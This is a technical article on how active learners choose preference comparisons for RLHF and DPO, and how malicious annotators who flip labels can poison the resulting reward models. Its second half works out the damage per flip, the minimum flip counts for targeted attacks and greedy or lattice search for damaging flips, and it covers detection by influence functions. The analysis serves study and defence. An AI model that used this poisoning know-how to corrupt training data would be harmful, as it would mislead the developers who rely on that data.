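# Active Query Selection and Malicious Labels in Preference Learning

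## How does a preference learner decide which comparisons to ask about?

Preference learning trains a machine-learning model on people's choices between alternatives. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt and developers train a large language model on many thousands of these picks. Labels are slow and expensive to collect, especially when the annotator has to be a doctor or an engineer. Researchers have therefore built active learners, systems that select which comparisons to have labelled instead of sampling them at random.

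Active selection saves money by giving each label more influence on the model, but this may also give more influence to annotators who lie. This worry often centres on close comparisons, where a false label is said to move the model furthest and to be indistinguishable from honest disagreement. Those two claims each need their own test, and so does the premise that active learners seek out close comparisons. That premise holds for some selection rules but not for others, including several recent ones.

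### From a comparison to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses an example comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One language model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

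Almost all the methods below assume the Bradley-Terry model of how such choices arise. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that an annotator prefers response $a$ to response $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)}+e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The probability that one option is preferred over another depends only on the gap between their rewards. With a gap of 0, each option has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-reward option's chance rises to 73% with a gap of 1 and 95% with a gap of 3. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so the learner cannot infer absolute quality from comparisons.

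A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers typically take a trained language model, remove its output layer and attach a head that yields a single number. They fit it by minimising the logistic loss, which for a comparison with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$ is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is 0.69 if the model scores the two responses equally, 0.05 if it scores the winner 3 points higher, and 3.05 if it scores the winner 3 points lower.

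In much of the theory, the language model is frozen and only a linear head is trained, $r(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a vector of features from the frozen network (4,096 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model). If $z=\phi(x,a)-\phi(x,b)$ is the difference between the two responses' features, the predicted gap is $\theta^\top z$, and fitting the model is ordinary logistic regression on the vectors $z$.

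Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Standard RLHF trains a language model $\pi$ to earn high reward while a penalty of strength $\beta$ holds it near a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy under that objective has a closed form. Solving it for the reward gives, up to a term that depends only on the prompt,

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

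The prompt term cancels in a comparison between two responses to the same prompt, so developers can put this implicit reward directly into the logistic loss and train the language model on the comparisons themselves.

### The active loop

An active learner repeatedly assembles a pool of unlabelled comparisons, scores them with an acquisition rule, gets labels for the top-scoring ones, and retrains. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, ran this loop with DPO. In each round, they sampled a large batch of prompts, had the current model write two responses to each, scored the resulting pairs, and sent the highest-scoring ones to the annotator (GPT-4). They then fine-tuned again from the original weights on all the labels collected so far, and stopped when the labelling budget ran out.

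The learner's choice depends on the pool it selects from. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, used a fixed list of prompts, each with two responses, so their rule chose among existing pairs. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 open-weight models from 12 families respond to every prompt, and their rules chose which two of the 30 responses to compare.

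In either design, the labels from one round help train the model that scores candidates in the next. A false label can therefore affect which comparisons are asked about later, as well as what the model learns. Random selection, the usual baseline, doesn't have this feedback.

### Close predictions and their two causes

A simple and widely used acquisition rule picks the comparison with the smallest predicted margin, $\arg\min_z|\hat\theta^\top z|$. Picking the highest label entropy comes to the same thing. If $p$ is the predicted chance that $a$ wins, the entropy is

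$$h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p),$$

which peaks at $p=\tfrac12$ and falls away evenly on both sides. Either way the learner asks about near-ties, the comparisons for which the current model predicts something close to 50:50.

A reward model can predict 50:50 for two different reasons, however. One is epistemic uncertainty, which means the model has too little data. For example, a model trained on comparisons about cooking and programming may well rate Zuma and Ramaphosa equally when it is given the South African president question, although almost any annotator who follows the news would pick the same answer. A few labels on similar questions would fix the error.

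Annotators will disagree about which of two equally well-written condolence messages is better if one is short and plain and the other is long and religious. Collecting a thousand labels instead of a hundred won't change the split. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and it is common in practice. Melo and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators on language-model comparisons at 60% to 75%.

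Label entropy is the same for both pairs. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) raised this objection to entropy-based selection in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, pointing to toy problems in which the learner keeps querying points near the decision boundary or in regions with noisy labels.

A preference learner can train several models and ask about comparisons on which they disagree. Christiano, Leike and colleagues did this in early work on simulated robots and Atari games, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained an ensemble of reward predictors, each on its own resample of the data, and drew many pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. People then judged the pairs on which the predictors varied most. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) writes the disagreement score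 as $f(1-f)$, where $f$ is the fraction of the ensemble that votes for clip $a$. Christiano and colleagues called the rule a crude approximation and found that it hurt performance on some tasks. Even so, *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) lists current work that still selects comparisons with reward-model ensembles.

Counting votes ignores how far each model's prediction is from 0.5. If five of ten models predict 0.49 and the other five predict 0.51, the vote splits evenly and the pair gets the maximum score of 0.25, even though all ten predictions indicate a toss-up. A vote-based rule can therefore drift back towards asking about uninteresting near-ties like this one.

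Expected information gain corrects for this. Houlsby and colleagues start from the expected fall in uncertainty about the parameters $\theta$ once the label $y$ arrives, given the data $D$ so far, and show that it equals

$$\underbrace{H[y\mid z,D]}_{\text{entropy of the average prediction}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid D}\,H[y\mid z,\theta]}_{\text{average entropy of each prediction}}.$$

They named the rule BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. A comparison scores high if the average prediction is uncertain but the individual models are confident and disagree with each other. When the ten models predict 0.49 and 0.51, the information gain is about 0.0003 bits. If five predict 0.05 and the other five 0.95, the average is again 0.5, but the gain is 0.71 bits. Ideally, the condolence messages score near zero and the president question scores high.

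How close practice comes to the ideal depends on the ensemble. Heads trained on the same data can converge on the same answer, which makes their agreement misleading. Melikidze and colleagues therefore penalize each head for moving away from its own random starting point, and the penalty fades over the rounds. When the learner picks a whole batch at once, the top-scoring comparisons may be nearly identical, so Melo and colleagues add a bonus for prompts from thinly covered regions of the feature space. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) raises a different objection, that information about the parameters may have little bearing on the predictions of interest.

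### Leverage

Classical statistics offers another way to measure what a label can teach. The Fisher information of one comparison, under the linear Bradley-Terry model, is

$$I(z)=p(1-p)\,zz^\top,\qquad p=\sigma(\theta^\top z).$$

Add these up over all the comparisons so far to get a matrix $H$. D-optimal design picks comparisons that maximise $\log\det H$, which shrinks the volume of the confidence region around $\theta$. For a single extra comparison the matrix determinant lemma gives

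$$\log\det\big(H+I(z)\big)-\log\det H=\log\big(1+p(1-p)\,z^\top H^{-1}z\big).$$

The learner ranks candidate comparisons by the product of $p(1-p)$ and $z^\top H^{-1}z$. The first factor measures how close the comparison is to a tie, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at an exact tie. The second is the leverage, which measures how far the comparison points in a direction that the data so far leave poorly determined. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (2024) uses the fact that, over a whole design, maximising the log-determinant is equivalent to minimising the largest leverage.

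The closest comparison may not have the most leverage. At a predicted gap of 2, $p(1-p)$ is 0.105, so a comparison outranks an exact tie if it has more than about 2.4 times the leverage. At a gap of 4, it needs about 14 times the leverage. Ties often have very little leverage. For example, two near-paraphrases of one answer have almost the same features, so $z$ is close to the zero vector and asking about the pair would teach the learner almost nothing. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply Fisher-information rules to the last layer of a neural reward model. They describe the ideal dataset as one that explores the feature space and compares responses with moderate reward differences.

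Information gain and D-optimal design rank comparisons in nearly the same order when the variance $s^2$ of the predicted gap is small. A Taylor expansion then gives an information gain of about $\tfrac12p(1-p)s^2$, and under the usual normal approximation $s^2$ is the leverage.

Some designs drop the factor $p(1-p)$ and sum plain $zz^\top$. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) argues that designs based on this linear approximation are not guaranteed to be optimal for preference data. Their matrix contains no labels, however, so the learner could choose every question before receiving any answers, which matters when annotators may lie. By contrast, *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning* (2026) proposes DOVE, a rule that maximises the expected increase in a log-determinant whose value depends on the answer received.

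Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, think that leverage-based rules neglect closeness. Their learner has a narrow job, to get the sign of every gap right, and for that job a wide confidence interval is harmless so long as it stays clear of zero. Suppose one comparison has a predicted gap of 3, give or take 2, and another a gap of 0.2, give or take 0.5. A rule that looks only at width picks the comparison with the gap of 3, whose winner is already settled. Zhao and Jun instead pick the comparison with the most "remaining uncertainty",

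$$\arg\max_z\;\big\{D(z)-|\hat\theta^\top z|\big\},$$

where $D(z)$ is the half-width of the interval and grows with the square root of the leverage. The scores here are −1 and 0.3, so the near-tie wins. Their criticism fits the unweighted designs exactly and the Fisher-weighted ones less well, since $p(1-p)$ already discounts lopsided pairs. It also rests on the goal. A learner that has to call every pair correctly has good reason to spend labels on near-ties; one that only has to find a good response to each prompt has less.

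### Rules from dueling bandits

*Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) defines a contextual dueling bandit as a problem in which a learner sees a context, picks two options, observes which one wins, and tries to find the best option for each context. For language models, the prompt is the context and the responses are the options. Melikidze and colleagues adapt several rules from this literature. For response $j$, let $r_j$ be the ensemble's average reward and $s_j$ the spread of its rewards. The upper bound is $u_j=r_j+\gamma s_j$ and the lower bound is $l_j=r_j-\gamma s_j$, where $\gamma$ is a scaling constant.

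InfoMax picks the pair whose win probability is least certain:

$$\arg\max_{j\neq k}\;\sigma(u_j-l_k)-\sigma(l_j-u_k).$$

When uncertainty is equal, InfoMax prefers pairs with a smaller predicted gap in quality, because $\sigma$ is steepest at zero. With bounds that allow the gap to move by 1 in either direction, a pair with a predicted gap of 0 scores 0.46 and a pair with a gap of 3 scores 0.10. Melikidze and colleagues describe InfoMax as pure exploration that ignores predicted quality. It does ignore the level of quality, but its score still depends on the predicted gap.

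Double Thompson sampling draws a random reward for each response between its lower and upper bounds and picks the response with the highest draw. It then redraws until a different response comes out highest. Early on, when the bounds are wide, almost any two responses can be paired. As the bounds narrow, the comparison becomes a close one between two good responses. MaxMinLCB reaches similar pairs without randomness. It picks the response whose worst-case chance of beating its toughest rival is highest, then pairs it with that rival.

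### Rules that pick wide gaps

APL, the rule of Muldrew and colleagues, runs in two stages. It first keeps the prompts on which the language model's own output is most varied, measured by the entropy of $\pi(y\mid x)$. That entropy concerns what the model might write and has nothing to do with which response an annotator would prefer. Among the remaining prompts, APL then picks the pairs with the largest implicit reward gap,

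$$\arg\max\;|\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)|.$$

These are the comparisons on which the model is most certain of the winner, the reverse of a smallest-margin rule.

The reason lies in the DPO gradient, which multiplies each comparison by the weight $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w))$. For a near-tie, the weight is about 0.5 whichever way the label goes. For a pair with a predicted gap of 3, it is 0.05 if the annotator agrees with the model and 0.95 if the annotator disagrees. Muldrew and colleagues expected the model to be confidently wrong often early in training, so that many of these labels would be large corrections. This assumes honest labels, since a false label on a pair with the same gap that the model already ranks correctly also gets a weight of 0.95. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little gain from APL over random selection. It calls the method "uncertainty-based",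 which is accurate for the first stage but not the second.

Melikidze and colleagues arrive at wide gaps from another direction. They build on the Delta Learning Hypothesis, which holds that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than the absolute quality of either. Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws random rewards as double Thompson sampling does, but pairs the highest response from one draw with the lowest from another. DeltaUCB has no random element. It takes the pair with the largest optimistic gap,

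$$\arg\max_{j\neq k}\;\sigma(u_j-l_k),$$

which amounts to maximising $r_j-r_k+\gamma(s_j+s_k)$. A pair can therefore win on a large predicted gap, on large uncertainty, or on some of each.

A related rule scores whole prompts. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, sample several responses to a prompt, compute the predicted win probability for every pair, and take the variance of those probabilities around their mean of one half. This preference variance differs from the ensemble variance of Christiano and colleagues, which measures how much several models' predictions vary for one pair. "Are you an AI assistant?" scores low because its responses are nearly identical, while "How to hack a computer?" scores high because it draws both refusals and compliance. Guo and colleagues prove that a low-variance prompt can produce only a small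 DPO gradient. Their result is an upper bound, so a high-variance prompt may still produce a small one.

The table sorts the rules by what pushes a comparison up the ranking. For the neural rules, ensemble spread stands in for leverage.

| Rule | Near-tie | High leverage or spread | Wide predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest margin, highest label entropy | Yes | No | No |
| Ensemble vote disagreement | Yes, if votes split | Partly | No |
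| Expected information gain | Only if the models contradict each other | Yes | No |
| D-optimal, Fisher-weighted | Partly | Yes | Only if leverage makes up for it |
| D-optimal, unweighted | No | Yes | No |
| Remaining uncertainty | Yes | Yes | No |
| InfoMax | Yes, at equal spread | Yes | No |
| Double Thompson sampling, MaxMinLCB | Often, among the best responses | Partly | No |
| APL | No | No | Yes |
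| DRTS | No | Partly | Yes |
| DeltaUCB | No | Yes | Yes |
| Preference variance (prompts) | No | No | Yes |

### Three attackers

The harm a malicious label can do also depends on who provides it and what they know. Throughout, the attacker can only flip labels, reporting the losing response as the winner.

The weakest attacker is a dishonest annotator who receives a fixed random share of the queries. With a 5% share of 1,000 labels, this annotator can flip about 50, but the acquisition rule determines which kinds of comparisons those are. Under smallest-margin selection nearly all of the 50 will be near-ties, under APL nearly all will have wide gaps, and under random selection they will resemble the pool as a whole. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) includes a simulated annotator close to this one, which mislabels a random 10%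 of the queries selected by ensemble disagreement. An annotator's share may not be fixed, however. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* has the learner choose the annotator along with the comparison, and under such a scheme a dishonest annotator who first built up a good record could expect to receive more queries.

A more capable attacker chooses which pairs to corrupt, up to a flip budget $C$. If the dataset is finished, the attacker can inspect every comparison and flip the labels that do the most damage. Against an active learner, the timing of the attack also matters. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) describes earlier work in which the attacker must corrupt outcomes before the learner selects a pair, so a flip can land on a pair the learner never asks about. To avoid this, the attacker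 needs to predict which pairs the learner will select, which is easier when the acquisition rule is deterministic, such as smallest margin, than when it samples at random.

In the setting of Di and colleagues, the learner picks a pair in round $t$ and an honest label $l_t$ is generated. The strong adversary sees both before deciding whether to flip the label, so it doesn't need to predict anything. If it flips the label, $c_t=1$ and the learner receives $1-l_t$; otherwise, $c_t=0$ and the learner receives $l_t$. The adversary's only limit is its budget, $\sum_t c_t\le C$.

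The strong adversary sees the honest label before deciding whether to flip it, so it can avoid flips that would help the learner. On a pair where 70% of honest annotators prefer the better response, an attacker who flips blindly will correct an honest mistake 30% of the time. The strong adversary leaves those mistaken labels alone and can keep its limited flips for the rounds that matter most.

Di and colleagues argue that attackers often know which pair the learner has selected. An intruder on a labelling platform could see the selected pairs. The dishonest annotator with the 5% share could also see them, but only within a limited queue. This annotator reads each pair before answering and knows what an honest answer would be.

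## How far does one flipped label move the model, and does closeness matter?

A flip replaces an honest label in the training data with the opposite label. Its effect on the model is therefore the difference between training on the false label and training on the honest one. For a linear reward model, this difference has a simple exact form that does not depend on the predicted gap between the two responses.

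### Why the predicted gap cancels

Let $v=\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)$, where $y_w$ is the response an honest annotator prefers. This is the feature difference $z$ from the previous section, with its sign set so that it points towards the honest winner. The predicted gap in that winner's favour is $\theta^\top v$. Training lowers the loss by stepping against the gradient, which is the vector of the loss's slopes with respect to the parameters. The two possible labels contribute these gradients:

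$$\text{honest: } -\sigma(-\theta^\top v)\,v,\qquad \text{flipped: } +\sigma(\theta^\top v)\,v.$$

Since $\sigma(u)+\sigma(-u)=1$ for every $u$, subtracting one from the other gives

$$\Delta g=\big[\sigma(\theta^\top v)+\sigma(-\theta^\top v)\big]\,v=v.$$

The table shows how the two weights trade off.

| Predicted gap in the honest winner's favour | Weight of the honest label | Weight of the false label | Total change |
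|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (model has the wrong winner) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 |

Flipping a label has the same total effect at a gap of 3 as at a near-tie, because the flip both adds a false label and removes an honest one. At a gap of 3, the false label has a large weight, but the honest label would have barely changed the model. At a near-tie, the false label has less weight, and the lost honest label would have had the same weight.

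The same result follows from the losses. The flipped loss minus the honest loss is $\theta^\top v$, so one flip adds a penalty to the training objective, equal to the predicted gap in the honest winner's favour. This penalty has the same slope everywhere.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves the corresponding theorem for DPO with log-linear policies, in which $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\phi(x,y))$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the normalising constants cancel and the implicit reward gap is linear in $\theta$. Flipping a label therefore shifts the gradient by $\beta v$ for every $\theta$. The result depends on the logistic loss, and some defences work by training with a different loss.

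The length of $v$ still matters. Because $|\theta^\top v|\le\|\theta\|\,\|v\|$, a pair with a wide predicted gap must have a long difference vector, but a near-tie can have one of any length. Flipping the label on two near-paraphrases barely moves the model, while two very different essays that score the same may have a long $v$, and flipping their label can move the model a lot.

### How many flips a targeted attack needs

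Yang and colleagues use the constant shift to study an attacker who sees a finished dataset and wants training to end at chosen parameters $\theta^\dagger$. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss at $\theta^\dagger$. Their loss includes a regularisation term that makes it strictly bowl-shaped, so training ends at $\theta^\dagger$ exactly when the attacked gradient is zero there. Each flip adds a fixed vector, and the attacker needs a set $F$ of flips with

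$$\beta\sum_{i\in F}v_i=-g^\dagger.$$

If every feature vector has length at most 1, each $v_i$ has length at most 2 and each flip contributes at most $2\beta$. An attacker who will accept a leftover gradient of length $\varepsilon$ therefore needs at least

$$|F|\;\ge\;\frac{\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

flips. With $\beta=0.1$, $\|g^\dagger\|=10$ and no tolerance, that is 50. Since $g^\dagger$ sums over all the comparisons, it usually grows with the dataset, so the bound tends to require a share of the labels more than a fixed number. Yang and colleagues point out that a smaller $\beta$ weakens each flip against a fixed $g^\dagger$. But $\beta$ also multiplies the honest labels' contribution to $g^\dagger$, so lowering it weakens honest and false labels together.

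The bound assumes that all the flips point in the most useful direction. A second result takes their directions into account. Let $B$ be the length of the longest flip vector and $\mu$ the largest absolute cosine between any two of them. No attack with $K$ flips can succeed if

$$(\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon)^2>B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big).$$

Ten flips at right angles to each other ($\mu=0$) can shift the gradient by at most about $3.2B$, compared with $10B$ for ten parallel flips ($\mu=1$). A dataset full of near-duplicate comparisons lets the effects of flips add up, but it also contains a larger number of honest labels that counteract them.

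Finding the smallest set of flips that succeeds is NP-hard in general, so Yang and colleagues offer two practical methods. One treats the search as finding a nearby point in a lattice. The other greedily picks, at each step, the flip whose direction best matches what remains of the target.

They tested both methods on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using features from a frozen DistilBERT text encoder. From a sample of 50 comparisons they chose 7 at random, calculated the gradient that flipping those 7 would cancel, and had both methods try to recover them. In a matched run both found all seven, the lattice method in 0.69 seconds and the greedy one in about 0.14 milliseconds. Retraining on the attacked labels moved the policy 0.224 away from the clean one in L1 distance, the sum of absolute differences in probability.

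Similar comparisons are easy to mistake for each other. On a larger sample of 401 comparisons with ten planted flips, the greedy method did better when the comparisons were dissimilar ($\mu=0.26$) than when Yang and colleagues drew them at random ($\mu=0.81$).

These experiments show that an attacker can quickly find a damaging set of flips when one exists. They are weaker evidence of how often one exists, because every target was constructed to be reachable and 7 flips out of 50 is 14% of the labels. Yang and colleagues also compare the 0.224 with a distance of 0.012 between policies trained on the recovered flips and the planted flips. The 0.012 is a weak basis for comparison, since that distance barely changed in runs where the lattice method missed most of the planted flips.

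### From the gradient to the parameters

The same shift in the gradient can move the parameters a little or a lot, depending on how sharply the loss curves. Let $\hat\theta$ be the fitted parameters and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss there, called the Hessian. For a linear reward model it is the summed Fisher information behind D-optimal design, to which each comparison adds $p(1-p)\,zz^\top$, plus any regularisation. After a flip, the gradient at $\hat\theta$ is $v$ instead of zero. Moving the parameters by $\Delta\theta$ changes the gradient by about $H\Delta\theta$, so the new minimum lies at

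$$\Delta\theta\approx-H^{-1}v.$$

*DIVINE* (2021), which proposes a way to find influential training points, derives the same expression for ordinary logistic regression, and the margin cancels there too. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) adds up the shifts for a set of relabelled points.

The flip lowers the predicted gap of its own pair by about $v^\top H^{-1}v$. This quantity is the pair's leverage, and information-based acquisition rules favor pairs with high leverage. The predicted gap of any other pair with feature difference $u$ falls by about $u^\top H^{-1}v$, so one false label can also affect unqueried pairs.

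Suppose a learner has 100 labels on comparisons that differ only by one unit of politeness, and 4 on comparisons that differ only by one unit of citation use. All 104 are near-ties, so each label adds 0.25 to its feature's entry in $H$. The entries are 25 for politeness and 1 for citations. One flip moves the politeness estimate by about $1/25=0.04$ and the citation estimate by about $1/1=1.0$.

Exact counts confirm this. If the politeness labels were split 50 to 50, one flip makes them 49 to 51. The log-odds (the logarithm of wins over losses) move by 0.040, and the predicted chance of winning falls from 50% to 49%. If the citation labels were split 2 to 2, one flip makes them 1 to 3, the log-odds move by 1.10, and the predicted chance falls from 50% to 25%. Every comparison here is equally close, so the whole difference comes from leverage.

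A D-optimal learner choosing its next question would score another politeness comparison at $\log(1+0.25\times0.04)=0.01$ and another citation comparison at $\log(1+0.25\times1)=0.22$. It would ask about citations, where a flip does most. The new label itself adds to $H$, which softens the effect slightly. If $q$ is the leverage before the question and $w=p(1-p)$, a flip of the new label moves its pair's predicted gap by about

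$$\frac{q}{1+wq},$$

or 0.8 here. Among equally close pairs, both this shift and the D-optimal score $\log(1+wq)$ rise with $q$, so the pair that ranks first is the pair on which a flip moves the prediction furthest.

Among pairs with the same D-optimal score, a flipped label moves the predicted gap further when that gap is wider, because a pair with a wider gap needs more leverage to reach the same score. For example, a flip on a pair with a predicted gap of 2 moves that gap about 2.4 times as far as a flip on an exact tie moves the tie's gap.

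A flipped label can move the estimate furthest in a direction that no earlier label has informed. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons identify only the parameter directions that affect reward differences. Until a comparison informs a given direction, $H$ has no inverse unless the loss includes regularisation. With a penalty of $\tfrac12\theta^2$ on a one-unit feature, the first label moves the estimate to 0.40, or to −0.40 if it is flipped. Without a penalty, a single label sends the estimate to plus or minus infinity.

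### Leverage falls as labels accumulate

A label that has high leverage when the learner requests it loses that leverage as the learner collects more labels on the same feature. A flip moves the estimate by 0.4 after ten citation labels and by 0.077 after 52. With 104 labels for near-ties, a D-optimal learner would eventually divide them evenly between the two features, so an attacker choosing the best single flip in the finished dataset could move an estimate by 0.077, compared with 1.0 under the original 100-to-4 split.

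For an attacker whose flips land at random, the two datasets are equally vulnerable by this measure. In the 100-to-4 dataset the average shift is $(100\times0.04+4\times1.0)/104$, which is also 0.077. This follows from an identity that holds for any unregularised fit with $n$ labels and $d$ independent features:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i^\top H^{-1}z_i=d.$$

Near-ties therefore have an average leverage of $4d/n$, regardless of which directions the learner queries. If $n$ and the closeness of the pairs are fixed, active selection can change how evenly leverage is spread across the labels, but it cannot raise the average.

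An active learner can raise the average leverage of its labels by stopping sooner. If it needs only half as many labels, the average doubles, and an attacker who can flip a fixed number of them does about twice as much damage per flip to the predictions for the flipped pairs. A dishonest annotator who answers a fixed 5% of the questions also gets half as many flips, so the total damage stays about the same.

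This analysis applies to a learner that refits on all its labels, so later honest answers can dilute the effect of an early false one. A learner that permanently discards hypotheses cannot recover this way. Neither the identity nor the dilution argument applies when a flip changes which questions come next.

### Parameters, probabilities and decisions

We can isolate the effect of closeness by asking 100 annotators to compare one pair of responses, A and B. Flipping one label turns a win for A into a win for B.

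| Honest wins for A | Log-odds before and after | Change in log-odds | Win probability | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 0 to −0.04 | 0.04 | 50% to 49% | Tie becomes a lead for B |
| 70 of 100 | 0.85 to 0.80 | 0.05 | 70% to 69% | A throughout |
| 95 of 100 | 2.94 to 2.75 | 0.19 | 95% to 94% | A throughout |

If the learner breaks ties in A's favour, one flip at 50 wins reverses its ranking. One flip at 95 wins moves the log-odds nearly five times as far but leaves the ranking unchanged. Reversing it would take 46 flips, enough to reverse the rankings of 46 tied pairs.

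The log-odds move further at 95 because lopsided labels carry less information. Each contributes $0.95\times0.05=0.0475$ to $H$, compared with 0.25 for a tie, so 100 lopsided labels leave the size of the gap less certain. Closeness therefore affects a flip's influence on the parameters through $H$, but in the opposite direction from the usual claim. A flip among many close labels moves the estimated gap less than a flip among equally many lopsided ones.

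Every flip here moves the estimated probability by one percentage point, however close the comparison. Flips on close comparisons therefore do the most harm if harm means reversed decisions, but not if it means error in the parameters or the predicted probabilities.

The right measure depends on how the reward model is used. A developer who generates several responses and keeps the top-scoring one uses only the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning weighs the size of each reward against a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so an error that leaves every ranking intact can still change the policy.

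Some reversed decisions matter more than others, but Zhao and Jun's every-pair goal counts a reversed near-tie as one full error. They contrast this goal with the suboptimality gap, the true reward lost when the model picks a worse response than the best available. They object that the gap doesn't count mistakes below the top choice, such as confusing the second-best response with the third.

Reversing a near-tie, however, increases the suboptimality gap only slightly. If 100 annotators split 50–50, the estimated log-odds have a standard error of 0.2. The true reward gap is then probably below 0.4, so choosing the worse option would lose less than 0.4 in reward.

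In a model with shared features, the label the attacker flips and the decision it reverses can also belong to different pairs. Let $u$ be the feature difference of a pair, signed so that its predicted gap $\hat\theta^\top u$ is positive. A flip on $v$ reverses that pair, to a first approximation, if

$$u^\top H^{-1}v>\hat\theta^\top u.$$

A flipped label can change a decision only if that decision is close relative to how strongly the flip affects it, whether or not the mislabeled comparison was itself close.

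In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two language models' answers. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model with one score per language model. Huang and colleagues searched for the fewest votes whose removal would change the leader, and found that removing 2 out of 57,477 was enough to put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. The two leading models had been close, but the two removed votes were from matchups between models far apart in the ranking, in which GPT-4-1106-preview lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

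Removing a vote takes away only the weight its existing label had, which is close to 1 for a surprising upset and about 0.5 for a near-tie, so a search for votes to remove will favour upsets. An attacker who can flip votes gets the full shift $v$ from any vote, so they don't need to look for existing upsets.

The experiment also shows how much it matters which votes are removed. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials, compared with all 100 on every other dataset they tried. A dishonest annotator who receives queries at random is closer to these random trials, while a strong adversary is closer to the search that needed to remove two votes.

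Changing the top-ranked model on MT-bench took far more human votes, 92 of 3,355. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because of its expert annotators and carefully designed questions. It also ranks only six models, so there are many more votes per model and fewer models with similar scores.

### What carries over to neural networks

The cancellation survives in a neural reward model $r_\theta$. A flip still adds the predicted gap to the loss, and Yang and colleagues show that it shifts the gradient by

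$$\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_w)-\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y_l).$$

For DPO, the log-probabilities of the two responses replace the rewards, and $\beta$ multiplies their difference. The weights on the honest and false labels again sum to 1 whatever the predicted gap, but the vector now depends on the current parameters. The network may represent two responses similarly early in training and very differently later, so the effect of flipping their label changes as the network learns.

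This makes a targeted attack harder to plan. The attacker has to compute a separate gradient for every comparison at the target parameters. Flips that cancel the gradient there only make the target a stationary point, where the loss is locally flat, so training may settle somewhere else. If the developer trains a separate reward model, its errors affect the language model only through policy optimisation. The linear results apply directly to fitting a linear head on a frozen network, where none of these complications arises.

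Researchers use influence functions to estimate how a trained network would change if one example counted slightly more. For a training loss $\ell$, the estimated change is $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell$, up to a constant. This resembles the formula for a flip, but it describes the effect of adding weight to the existing label.

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the influence score for DPO, which contains the factor $1-\sigma(\text{implicit reward gap})$. This factor is close to zero for an honest label the model has already learned well, so the label has almost no influence, but flipping it would still have the full effect. A developer who uses influence scores to decide which honest labels to protect would therefore overlook these pairs.

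*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) reports an early test on a spam filter, with 10% of the training labels flipped at random. Checking the most influential emails first repaired the data faster than starting with those with the highest loss. Both rankings depend on how badly a label disagrees with the model, but influence also depends on leverage.

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a reward model built on Llama-3-8B with 42 million trainable parameters. Inverting a Hessian of that size is impractical, so they approximated the inverse and compressed each comparison's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. They flipped 6.56% of the labels in a set of 15,000 comparisons to favour longer responses, then scored each label by its estimated effect on a validation set in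 which the preferred responses were both helpful and short.

These scores identified the flipped labels better than GPT-4o or several outlier detectors did, which suggests that the inverse-Hessian formula remains useful in a large network. A malicious annotator's flips would be harder to detect, because all the flips in this test pushed the model towards longer answers and Min and colleagues built the validation set to expose that bias.

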